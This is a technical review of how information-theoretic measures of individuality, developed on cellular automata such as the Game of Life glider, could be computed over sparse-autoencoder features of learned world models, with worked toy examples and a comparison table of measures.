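# Sparse-autoencoder features as units for detecting individuals in learned world models

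## Cells, world models and sparse autoencoders

In theoretical biology and artificial life research, an individual is a part of a system that holds together and persists as one thing while its material changes. A bacterium clearly qualifies, but viruses and ant colonies are harder to classify. Several groups have tried to define a measure of individuality that a computer can calculate from a system's states. They developed their measures on cellular automata, which are simulated worlds made of a grid of cells. The designer of such a world specifies its smallest parts, so researchers don't have to identify them.

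A world model is a neural network that has learned from data to predict how an environment changes, often in response to actions. It represents the present situation as a vector of numbers, its latent state, which does not come divided into such parts. If the environment contains a ball or an animal, the vector should contain some trace of it. Finding that trace with a measure of individuality requires first choosing units, the variables that the measure takes as its smallest parts. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are an obvious candidate. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. No published study appears to have computed a measure of individuality over SAE features of a world model. There is research on each component, and the case for combining them is inferred from that research.

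### The Game of Life and its glider

Each cell of a cellular automaton is in one of a finite number of states. At every time step it takes a new state, which depends only on its own present state and those of its neighbours, and all cells follow the same rule. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, a cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and any other dead cell stays dead.

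The rule does not mention any larger object, yet larger objects appear. The best known is the glider, a pattern of five live cells:

```
step 0      step 1      step 4
. # . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # #
```

After one step, three of the five cells are still live, two have died and two others have come to life. After four steps, the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right, and only one of the five starting cells is live. After eight steps, the shape is back again, but none of the starting cells is live.

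*An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) uses the glider as a toy model of a minimal persistent individual. By its criterion, a glider at one step is the same as a glider at the next if the later one lies entirely within the light cone of the earlier one, that is, among the cells that the earlier one could have influenced. The same glider can take sixteen configurations over time (two forms, each in two mirror images and four orientations).

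As Doubrovinski (2026) explains in *Individuality from information and intervention*, automaton patterns suit this work because they have no membranes or other built-in boundaries, so a measure cannot rely on these to find a glider. But a person watching the screen spots the glider at once, so the measure can be checked against that person's judgment. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, note that researchers have found most such patterns by eye, in slow manual searches, and that quantitative measures of individuality exist but remain difficult to implement. Information theory suits these measures because earlier work, reviewed in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), describes oscillators as storing information, gliders as transferring it and collisions between gliders as modifying it.

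Exact results are also possible when the cells are known. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) examined the glider in terms of autopoiesis, the theory of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that a living system is a network of processes which keeps producing itself and its own boundary. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) considered a glider and two layers of surrounding cells, 78 cells in all, and sorted every possible arrangement of them by what happens next. Of the arrangements with a glider at the centre, about one in 786 still has its glider a step later. They also found that the cells on which survival depends differ from one transition to the next, and that some lie outside the glider.

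Doubrovinski defines an intervention as replacing the contents of a finite set of cells at a chosen moment, then letting the rule continue to run. Interventions are needed because two identical gliders far apart have the same contents, so comparing contents cannot tell them apart. Changing one glider, however, alters its future without altering the other's.

### World models and their latent states

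*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes a latent world model as a pair of learned functions. An encoder infers the latent state z_t from the observations and actions so far. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z_t and the action a_t, ẑ_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t). Designs differ mostly in the kind of latent state they use.

The Dreamer family consists of agents that learn their behaviour from trajectories generated by their own world model. In DreamerV3, the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the latent state joins two vectors. One is a recurrent state h_t, which a network computes from the previous step:

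h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The other, which Hafner and colleagues call z_t, is a discrete code that the encoder samples given h_t and the current image. Without an image, the model samples the code from h_t alone, so it can run forward on its own predictions. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026), an extension of DreamerV3, uses a code of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. By design, no entry of h_t corresponds to a particular spot in the image.

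IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*) comes closer to a grid. Its autoencoder turns each image into a few tokens, each the index of the nearest vector in a learned table. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the tokens of the next image one at a time. In the version that Zhang (2026) studied in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, an image of 64 × 64 pixels becomes a 4 × 4 grid of tokens from a table of 512. Like a cell, each token therefore has a rough position and a finite set of possible values. But the rule for predicting tokens isn't local, because each prediction draws on all the tokens before it, from anywhere in the image.

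Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict the latent state of a future observation without reconstructing its pixels. Some, such as I-JEPA, have no decoder (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, *One Lens, Many Worlds*, 2026). The encoder divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each, and sometimes another for the whole image. *Juno* (2026), a robot-control model, predicts with the whole-image vector and keeps the patch grid for spatial detail. *JEPA-WAM* (2026), also a robot-control model, uses the patch vectors of a pretrained encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, as its latent state without pooling them into one.

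Decent evidence suggests that such states encode objects in a simple form. Zhang trained linear probes on IRIS and on DIAMOND, a world model that generates images by diffusion, for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted here on 10,000 frames to predict a known quantity such as the ball's horizontal position. Its score is R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always giving the average. In Breakout, the probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position with 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, a visually simpler game, scores for the ball's position reached 0.97 and 0.98. Nonlinear probes improved on the best linear scores by at most 0.10.

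Probes recovered the paddle's position in Breakout almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 for both models, but a linear probe on the raw pixels also scores 0.9989. The ball result is more informative, because raw pixels give −1.31 for its horizontal position. Zhang also pushed the internal states of IRIS along the probe directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This shows that the directions have some effect, but not that the predicted ball moved, because a large enough push in almost any direction should disturb a prediction.

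Detecting an individual also takes more than decoding its position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and the joint-embedding model LeWM on three elementary control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Nonlinear probes decoded positions with 0 to 7 per cent of the error of a shuffled control in most conditions, and velocities with 3 to 22 per cent. They then tested whether predicting in latent space gives the same result as running the real system and encoding the outcome. The two did not agree for any of the models. In the cart task, predictions by the models trained on images diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. This is a serious problem because individuality concerns persistence, and a model whose latent state encodes a ball's position may still predict its motion wrongly.

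A more basic limit of probes is that they need labeled training data. To label it, a researcher must already know that there is a ball and where it is, and someone looking for unknown individuals doesn't know this.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measures themselves rest on a little information theory, and coins are enough to explain it. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

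H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. If a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result honestly, the report and the coin share 1 bit. If the friend names a side without looking, they share nothing.

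Conditional mutual information is what Y adds about X for someone who already knows a further variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If Z is a photograph of the coin, the friend's honest report adds nothing, and the 1 bit falls to 0. Conditioning can also increase the information. Suppose two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and a lamp lights when they differ. The lamp is lit half the time however A fell, so on its own it carries no information about A. Someone who can see B can tell from the lamp how A fell, so for them it carries 1 bit. Measures of individuality use conditional terms like these to separate the information a set of units carries about its own future from the information its surroundings add.

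All of these quantities require probabilities, but the Game of Life is deterministic. The probabilities can come from a collection of many runs or from intervention. Doubrovinski intervenes by treating every possible state of a region as equally likely, holding the rest of the configuration fixed, and looking at how the region's state affects what happens elsewhere. Measured this way, the same two cells can be tightly coupled or unconnected, depending on the cells around them. For example, a fair coin might determine whether one neighbour of a dead cell is live. If exactly two of the other seven neighbours are live, the dead cell comes to life only when that neighbour is live, so 1 bit passes from the neighbour to the cell. If all seven are dead, the cell stays dead either way and no information passes.

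### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE supplies candidate units without labels. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is a vector of n numbers taken from inside a network, in our case a latent state. The encoder turns x into a vector f of m activations, and the function σ keeps them at zero or above, with most at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of x. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation, and the set of m directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus the constant vector b_dec. Usually m is larger than n. For one layer of the small language model GPT-2, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304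 features.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f) + α L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes codes that are not sparse, for example by summing the activations, and a larger λ gives a sparser code but a larger error. Some designs need the auxiliary term L_aux, for instance to bring inactive features back into use. The TopK variant controls sparsity more directly. Its σ keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features in advance.

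A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the latent vector be x = (3, 2, 1) and let the dictionary hold four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- d₄ = (−1, 0, 0)

Suppose for simplicity that the encoder takes the dot product of x with each of these same directions and that both constant vectors are zero. The four products are 3, 2, 1 and −3. With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest, so the code is f = (3, 2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6). This differs from x by (0, 0.8, −0.6), which is the omitted term 1d₃. The squared length of this error is 1, about 7 per cent of the squared length of x, which is 14.

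The loss scores each vector separately and has no term for time, objects or the next latent state. Nothing in the loss ensures that a feature will follow a ball across the screen, so if one does, that reflects the structure of the latent states. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). Their experiments on language models cast doubt on whether SAEs find such a set, partly because the features change with the size of the dictionary.

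### Four properties of a cell

By definition, each cell in a cellular automaton has a location, a set of possible states and an update rule, and can be set without changing the other cells.

Whether a feature has a location depends on the model. In Dreamer's recurrent vector, it has none. In a grid of patch vectors, one dictionary can serve every patch, so the same feature may be active in several places at once. A feature's activation can be any number from zero upwards, whereas a cell in the Game of Life is either live or dead. The world model's dynamics are a kind of rule, since they produce the next latent state. But they act on the whole latent vector, including the part that the active features don't reproduce, so two latent states with the same feature activations can have different successors.

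WorldModelLens, the software of Challagundla and colleagues, can overwrite chosen activations in a recorded run and replay it to show the effect on the model's predicted future. However, an edit meant to set one feature can also change others. In the small example, suppose we add 3d₃ to the latent vector, intending to switch on only the third feature. The four products become 3, 2, 4 and −3, and TopK now returns (3, 0, 4, 0). The second feature is now zero in the code, although the latent vector contains as much of d₂ as before.

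In Doubrovinski's framework, the system has to specify which states can be set independently, because information does not determine this. The Game of Life specifies which states these are. For a dictionary of features, the researcher has to specify them and defend the choice, and do the same for whatever stands in for a place, a list of states and a rule. Which of these four does a feature have, and how much of a measure of individuality is left without the others?

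## Choosing a measure and seeing what it asks of its units

Some measures need only a record of the units over time, while others need a researcher to put the units into every possible combination of states. Four families of measures matter here, and a toy world of two bits is enough to compare them. The bit a is set by a fair coin toss at the start and never changes. The bit b is noise, drawn independently at every step and equal to 1 with probability 0.1. A sensible measure should identify a as the only persisting thing in this world.

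### Autonomy and leakage

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, treat an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They divide the world into a candidate set of units, in state S, and everything else, in state E. Writing S′ for the set's next state, they define:

A* = I(S′;S)

nC = I(S′;E|S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

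Autonomy, A*, is the information the set carries about its own next state. Non-closure, nC, is what the surroundings add for someone who already knows the set, so it measures leakage from outside. A is a stricter version of autonomy, which counts only what the surroundings could not have predicted. The three are linked, because the information that set and surroundings together carry about S′ can be divided in two ways:

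A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

In the toy world, the set {a} has an A* of 1 bit and an nC of 0. For the set {b}, both are 0. {b} is noise and doesn't leak, because nothing outside it helps to predict it. Low leakage is therefore weak evidence of an individual unless autonomy is also high.

The difference A* − A, called non-trivial closure, is large when a set already contains information about its surroundings. If a second frozen bit always matched a, {a} would have an A* of 1 and an A of 0, so the difference would be 1. A set that is closed in this sense can still be under constant outside influence if it already predicts that influence.

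In the preprint version, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) give the same formulas but interpret A* − A differently. They expect it to be high for colonies, where individual and environment act in synergy, and A to be high for single organisms. This has the sign wrong, because synergy lowers A* − A. If S′ depends on S and E as the lamp in the earlier example depends on the two coins, A* is 0 and A is 1, so the difference is −1. They mention this case themselves. In the journal version, Krakauer and colleagues use A* for organisms and A for colonies. They define A* − A as the information that set and surroundings share minus the information available only from the two combined, so synergy correctly lowers the difference. Their simulation of two coupled binary units fits this reading: as the joint influence of set and surroundings grows,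 A* falls and A becomes the larger of the two.

To find the edge of an individual, the preprint starts with a small set and moves units into it from the surroundings. If autonomy rises and leakage falls, the new unit belongs. If autonomy doesn't rise, it was part of the environment. The difficulty is that autonomy never falls. When a set S takes in further units D, with next state D′, its autonomy becomes

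A*(S and D) = A*(S) + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S)

and neither of the added terms can be negative. In the toy world this does no harm, since adding b to {a} leaves A* at 1 bit and the procedure leaves b out. But suppose the world also contains c, a second frozen bit from a separate coin toss. Then {a, c} has an A* of 2 bits and still no leakage, so the procedure merges two bits that have nothing to do with each other. Taken to its end, the best individual is the whole world, which has the highest autonomy and no surroundings to leak from.

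Both versions state that autonomy can't decrease as units are added. Only the 2020 version adds that the measures therefore don't locate precise boundaries without a penalty on the size of the set. Krakauer and colleagues don't specify that penalty, and the obvious choice, a fixed penalty per unit, fails here. If the penalty is below 1 bit, c adds more autonomy than the penalty subtracts, so it is included with a. At any higher penalty, not even a is worth including. Separating a from c requires some test of whether they belong together, which autonomy doesn't provide.

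Later work has sometimes overlooked this. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* attributes to Krakauer and colleagues a definition in which an individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts do, and adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. Plain A* can never meet the second condition. The ecosystem study also represents a group's environment by one number, the total population of all the other species. This makes nC easier to calculate, but the total may hide the influence of a particular species. Summarizing thousands of features as a single "rest of the world" variable would create the same problem.

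Some shortcut is necessary, though. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. The smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 has 768 features, which allows about 10²³¹ divisions.

These measures ask little of a unit. It needs a value at each step and a joint probability distribution with the other units, and Krakauer and colleagues assume a finite number of values for simplicity. It doesn't need a place, neighbours or a rule of its own. However, E has to contain everything outside the set that matters, including whatever part of the latent state the features leave out. One formula in the preprint helps with this. If the set and its surroundings together determine the probabilities of what comes next, then

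nC ≥ I(S_{n+1}; S_{n−1} | S_n)

If the set's earlier state helps predict its next state even when its present state is known, then information is coming in from outside the set. A researcher can check this from the set's own record, without measuring the surroundings, but a value of zero doesn't rule out information coming in.

The preprint also concedes that it offers no way to identify the best variables or the right time scale. Krakauer and colleagues hoped that the search for individuals would determine both.

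### Patterns that move from cell to cell

A fixed set of variables suits a frozen bit but not a glider, because the glider moves. Once it has left its starting cells, the A* of those cells no longer describes the glider.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, therefore looks for entities among spatiotemporal patterns instead of sets of variables. A pattern fixes the values of particular cells at particular times. It can include different cells at different steps, so a whole glider track can be one pattern. This also avoids having to match objects from one step to the next, which is hard when two gliders collide. Filters that pick out gliders at each step don't determine which glider, if any, is the same one afterwards. Biehl finds the same gap in accounts based on Markov blankets (boundaries that screen a system's inside from its outside).

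The measure compares the probability of a pattern x with the probabilities its parts would give if they were independent. For one way π of cutting the pattern into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, the specific local integration is

SLI_π(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) …) ]

The complete local integration is the lowest value over all ways of cutting into parts. If it is positive, every part makes the rest more probable. Biehl compares this to living things, where half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also have a positive value, so the measure detects entities in general, not only agents.

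In the toy world, the pattern "a is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability 1/2, as does each of its halves, so its integration is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. If we add "b is 1 now" to the pattern, the complete integration drops to 0, because b is independent of the rest. Adding the value of c has the same effect. So this measure separates a and c, which autonomy merged, and it needs no added penalty for size.

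The measure takes a lot of computation. The five live cells of a glider at two consecutive steps make a pattern of ten values, which can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Biehl expects the calculation to be infeasible for large systems without significant approximations, and the examples in the thesis are systems of two variables. The measure also requires probabilities for whole patterns, most of which will be rare in any recording. Its units must have a finite number of states, but SAE activations are continuous, so a researcher would have to bin their values first.

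Biehl's point about gliders still matters for features. If one feature stays with a ball wherever it goes, a fixed set of features is enough. If the dictionary has one feature for a ball on the left and another for a ball on the right, the ball moves between features much as a glider moves between cells.

### Integration and the rule for units

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed since 2004. It includes a procedure for deciding which units form one system, and researchers can use that procedure without accepting any of the theory's claims about experience.

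Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start with a table of transition probabilities. A researcher puts the units into every possible state and notes the probability of each state that follows. For a candidate set, the units outside it stay fixed in their current state. The procedure then finds the next state that the set's current state s most strongly specifies, s′, and cuts the set into parts by replacing some of the connections between them with noise. The loss is

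φ_e = p(s′|s) log₂ [ p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s) ]

A similar formula gives the loss for the set's most likely cause, and the smaller of the two is the cut's overall loss. The set's integrated information, φ_s, is the overall loss at the weakest cut, the one whose loss is the smallest fraction of the maximum possible for that cut. If no connection runs from one part of the set to another, φ_s is 0.

When candidate sets overlap, only the one with the highest φ_s is kept. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.06 alone, so the pair is kept. Unlike A*, φ_s can fall when a set grows, which gives the individual a definite boundary.

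The units have to meet several conditions. They have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps. Given the present state of the whole system, the next state of each unit must be independent of the next states of the others:

p(u′|u) = p(u′₁|u) p(u′₂|u) … p(u′_n|u)

There is also a rule about what can be a unit at all. A group J of smaller parts qualifies only if its own integrated information is higher than that of every subset of J:

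φ_s(J) > φ_s(K) for every smaller set K inside J

Otherwise, the supposed unit reduces to its constituents. A researcher who uses features as units would have to show this for each one, starting by saying what a feature's constituents are. The obvious candidates are the entries of the latent vector. But *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016), which works out how to group small elements into larger ones, allows each small element to belong to only one unit. Features violate this condition because a learned direction usually has non-zero values in many entries, and each entry contributes to many directions. Even in the earlier dictionary of four directions, d₂ and d₃ both use the second and third entries.

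Treating features as the smallest units would avoid the question of their constituents, but the table of transitions would then need a row for every combination of feature states, most of which never occur. A dictionary of 20 features, each either on or off, has 1,048,576 combinations, but a TopK encoder that allows three active features can produce at most 1,351 of them.

Even with acceptable units, the level of description with the highest φ_s can depend on noise. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) compared a pair of noisy units, each of which roughly computes whether both are on, with a single larger unit that is on only when both members of the pair are. The single unit has the higher φ_s when the noise parameter is above 0.096, and the pair does when it is below.

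Mayner and colleagues also changed the measure, in a way that makes it awkward for this subject. They argue that a system needs real alternatives, and they cap φ_s by, among other things,

−log₂ p(s′|s)

If the next state is certain, this is log₂ 1, which is 0. The frozen bit a therefore scores 1 under the 2022 formula and 0 under the revised one. The highest score a single bit can now get is 0.427, when it stays the same with probability 0.744. The Game of Life is deterministic, so every set of its cells scores 0, including the cells of a glider. This means that the revised measure, applied to individual cells, fails the simplest test available, which is to detect an obvious individual. Grouping cells into larger units might bring some uncertainty back.

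Continuous activations cause a different problem. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, examined version 3.0 of the theory, in which the measure is written Φ. Calculating Φ starts with treating all past states as equally likely. No such distribution exists for a variable with no upper limit, and a feature's activation usually has no fixed limit. Grouping the values into bins helps, but it can make a variable's next state depend on more than its present state, and Φ isn't defined for such a variable. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a random walk recorded only as above or below a threshold. The walk's next position depends only on its present one, but the record's next value also depends on its earlier values, because a walk that has just crossed the threshold is more likely to cross back than one that crossed it long ago.

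Practical versions of integrated information avoid much of this. They use the distribution of states that actually occurred, and they accept continuous values. One common version, which *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) applies to systems that include cellular automata, splits the whole X into two parts M₁ and M₂ and asks how much prediction the split loses:

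Φ = I(X;X′) − I(M₁;M₁′) − I(M₂;M₂′)

The frozen bits a and c give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the measure correctly treats them as separate. But it handles redundant bits badly. If two frozen bits are always equal, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as though they belonged together less than two independent bits do. This matters for dictionaries, which often contain several features for nearly the same thing. Two features that both track one ball could count as evidence against the ball being an individual.

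### How a change of variables changes the verdict

So far, the toy world came with a and b as its units. Suppose a researcher has found different ones:

u = a

v = a XOR b

XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The recoding loses no information, because b can be recovered as u XOR v.

The set {v} now leaks. Since b is usually 0, v is a copy of a that is wrong one time in ten, with new errors at every step. Two consecutive values of v differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Let h(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone who knows only the present v is uncertain about the next one by h(0.18) = 0.68 bits. Someone who also knows u is uncertain only about the new error, which is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. So

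nC = h(0.18) − h(0.1) ≈ 0.21 bits

The other quantities change as well:

| Set | A* | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {u} | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| {v} | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The first coding has one persistent thing and some unrelated noise, while the second has two persistent things, each containing information about its surroundings. Although u is the same bit as a, its A* − A is different because its surroundings now include a noisy copy of it. The check on a set's own history finds the leak but recovers only about 0.09 of the 0.21 bits.

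φ_s happens to survive this recoding. Under the 2022 formula, {u} scores 1 just as {a} did, and the pair scores 0 because v has no effect on u. Other recodings do change it. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, show that a system with positive Φ can turn into one with a Φ of 0 when nothing changes except which binary label stands for which state. They used version 3.0, but a clock with four states shows how this works:

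```
step          1    2    3    4    then back to 1
coding one    00   01   11   10
coding two    00   01   10   11
```

The same clock scores differently under the two codings. In coding one, the left bit copies the right bit, and the right bit becomes the opposite of the left. Each depends on the other, and the pair scores 2 by the 2022 formula. (All the cuts tie because each causes as much loss as that cut can, and the formula breaks ties by taking the cut with the largest loss.) In coding two, the right bit flips at every step regardless of the left, so there is no feedback and the pair scores 0. Autonomy changes just as much. If the clock starts at a random point, neither bit of coding one predicts its own next value at all, while the right bit of coding two predicts its own perfectly and has no leakage.

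In this example, it seems right to choose the coding with the least leakage, so b is the better variable if {v} leaks and {b} doesn't. But a free search over codings will also find closed "individuals" in systems that contain nothing but a cycle. This is because any deterministic cycle with an even number of states, such as the clock, contains a perfectly closed bit: whether the system is at an odd or an even position.

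One reason to take SAE features seriously is that their training loss has no term for closure. If a few features turned out to be autonomous and to leak little, the choice of units would not have guaranteed that result. Sparsity also favours the better coding in the toy world, a and b, where the number of bits equal to 1 averages 0.6, compared with 1.0 for u and v. But that is one small example, and sparse units need not be the ones that leak least.

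### What has to stay fixed

Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for every relabelling that preserves the system's transitions. That requirement is too strong for a measure of individuality, as Doubrovinski explains in the most explicit treatment of the problem.

Doubrovinski's theory combines interventions with algorithmic information, which applies to single objects and needs no probabilities. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. An individual's history is a lineage, a sequence of regions that meets two conditions up to a threshold of k bits. The contents of each region and the next must determine each other to within k bits, so change is gradual, although over many steps everything may be replaced. The lineage must also carry changes forward. Suppose a researcher overwrites an early region with new contents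 d and then looks at the response r in a later region. For at least three quarters of all possible choices of d, it must be true that

K(d | z, r) ≤ k

where z stands for the rule, the time, the position of the early region and the state of everything outside it. In other words, the later region still shows what the researcher wrote. A short program must also be able to find the later region from z, which rules out a "descendant" assembled from cells scattered wherever the information happened to end up. Lineages belong to the same individual if changes pass between them, directly or through others.

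No program can calculate K in general. For the condition above, however, Doubrovinski proves that K is close to the logarithm of the number of choices of d that would have produced the same response, so counting those choices is enough to approximate K.

The main worked case is the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. Any square pattern q cells wide divides into four separate individuals by step q, and at powers of two from then on each carries an exact copy of the original. The verdict holds for thresholds from a small constant up to roughly q² bits, the most information the square can hold, so it doesn't depend on a careful choice of k. (Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results, under Doubrovinski's direction.)

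Doubrovinski proves that renaming the cells in any computable way and relabeling each cell's states separately leaves the verdicts unchanged, apart from a constant shift in the thresholds. The condition that a descendant be of nearly minimal size needs a further proviso. The theorem doesn't cover recodings that merge several cells into one, or arbitrary one-to-one recodings of whole configurations. It therefore doesn't cover the change from (a, b) to (u, v), where v depends on two of the old units, or the change between the two codings of the clock.

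No theory of this sort could allow every one-to-one recoding of whole configurations, because a run would then be only a succession of distinct global states. It would have no parts, so there would be no fact about whether it contains one glider or two. The parts must be supplied separately. With features, they come from the dictionary, and two dictionaries that describe the same latent states equally well can yield different individuals.

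Doubrovinski also proves that a recording isn't enough, however good the measure applied to it. In the proof, each cell holds two bits, a mark and a signal. Under the first rule, nothing ever changes. Under the second, marks stay where they are, but every signal moves one cell to the right at each step. Suppose we write the same pattern of marks in two places and set all signals to 0. Nothing changes under either rule, so the two runs are identical forever, and any calculation based on the run alone must give the same answer for both. If we then overwrite the first copy, including its signals, the second copy doesn't change under the first rule, so the copies are independent. Under the second rule, the copies are connected, because the new signals reach the second copy and bring about one bit of information for each cell of the pattern.

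Knowing which interventions have an effect isn't enough either. The rules in Doubrovinski's second pair both move a pattern to the right, but one preserves the contents of each cell and the other reduces them to a single bit. This reduction leaves the starting pattern unchanged, so the two runs are again identical. The same interventions have effects in the same places under both rules, and only the amount of information that arrives differs. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves a similar pair of results for self-reproduction, showing that both interventions and information relative to the rule are necessary.

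The first result is about a single run, so A* and nC can still be useful. They use many runs, and if some of those contain signals, the statistics can reveal the connection. But a recording can't show the influence of something that never varied in it. A feature that was inactive throughout the data may still link two others, and finding out requires intervening on the world model.

Two of Doubrovinski's other assumptions are harder for a world model to meet. The first is that the rule is deterministic. DreamerV3 samples part of its latent state, so a researcher would have to record the random draws and count them as part of the configuration. The second is that each cell depends on a known, finite set of others. A dictionary is finite, but in a single latent vector it seems likely that nearly every feature influences nearly every other within one step. If so, almost any set of features counts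 as connected, and its immediate surroundings are all the remaining features. The conditions on connectedness and surroundings, which exclude many candidate sets on a grid, would then exclude almost none. They might exclude more if the latent state were a grid of patch vectors and distant patches influenced each other only weakly.

### A checklist for features

I think A* and nC are the right place to start, mainly because they require the least of their units. They need some measure of integration to keep unrelated features apart, and interventions to find connections that don't appear in the recording. The other measures are more discriminating, but they depend on properties that cells have by definition and that features may not have.

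| Measure | What a unit must have | What the researcher must supply | How SAE features compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* and nC (Krakauer and colleagues) | A value at each step, from a finite set in the published version, and the same identity throughout | Joint probabilities for consecutive steps, everything relevant outside the set, and a cost on size | Values are available but continuous, and the part of the latent state that features omit belongs to the surroundings |
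| Complete local integration (Biehl) | A finite number of states | The probability of each pattern and of all its parts | An individual may pass from feature to feature, but only very small patterns are practical |
| φ_s (Albantakis and colleagues) | Finite states, a next state independent of the other units' next states given the present, and more integration than any of its subsets | Transition probabilities from interventions in every state | Features overlap in the latent vector, and many combinations never occur |
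| Φ as whole minus parts (*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*) | A value at each step, which may be continuous | Joint probabilities and a search over cuts | Feasible for small sets, but near-duplicate features can make it negative |
| Lineages (Doubrovinski) | Finite states including a resting state, independence under intervention, and a known set of influences | A deterministic rule and the response to overwriting whole regions | Zero activation could serve as the resting state, but independent setting and local influence remain to be shown |

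## Choosing the unit and following it through time

Even A* and nC need units that stay the same from one step to the next, as cells do by definition. In a world model, the units could be the raw coordinates of the latent vector, discrete codes, object slots, latents trained to be sparse or separate, or the features of an SAE trained afterwards.

### Coordinates, codes and slots

Raw coordinates omit nothing, and the dynamics model works on them directly, but in some models the axes are arbitrary. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so in joint-embedding models trained with LeJEPA, which pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. Rotating all the vectors changes neither that distribution nor the distances between successive states, so training favours no particular rotation. A single coordinate may therefore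 blend several quantities in the world.

Blending can hide an individual. Suppose z₁ is a position whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and z₂ is fresh noise at every step, both Gaussian with variance 1. The A* of z₁ is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.20 bits

while z₂ has none, and neither leaks. Now rotate the axes, so that the units are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each has a correlation of only 0.45 with its own next value. Its A* falls to 0.16 bits and its nC rises to 0.21, so one clear individual has become two units that leak more than they retain. The measures won't always expose a bad rotation, either. The theorem behind the argument of Zheng and colleagues assumes that every quantity in the world persists equally, and in that special case A* and nC are the same for every rotation.

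The axes of Dreamer's recurrent state, by contrast, aren't arbitrary. According to Alyahya and colleagues, Dreamer computes each new state with a gated recurrent unit, which mixes old and new values in a separate proportion for each coordinate. But a single coordinate doesn't necessarily represent a single thing. In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand compared this state with the true contents of the tile-based game Crafter and found information about each material spread over many coordinates.

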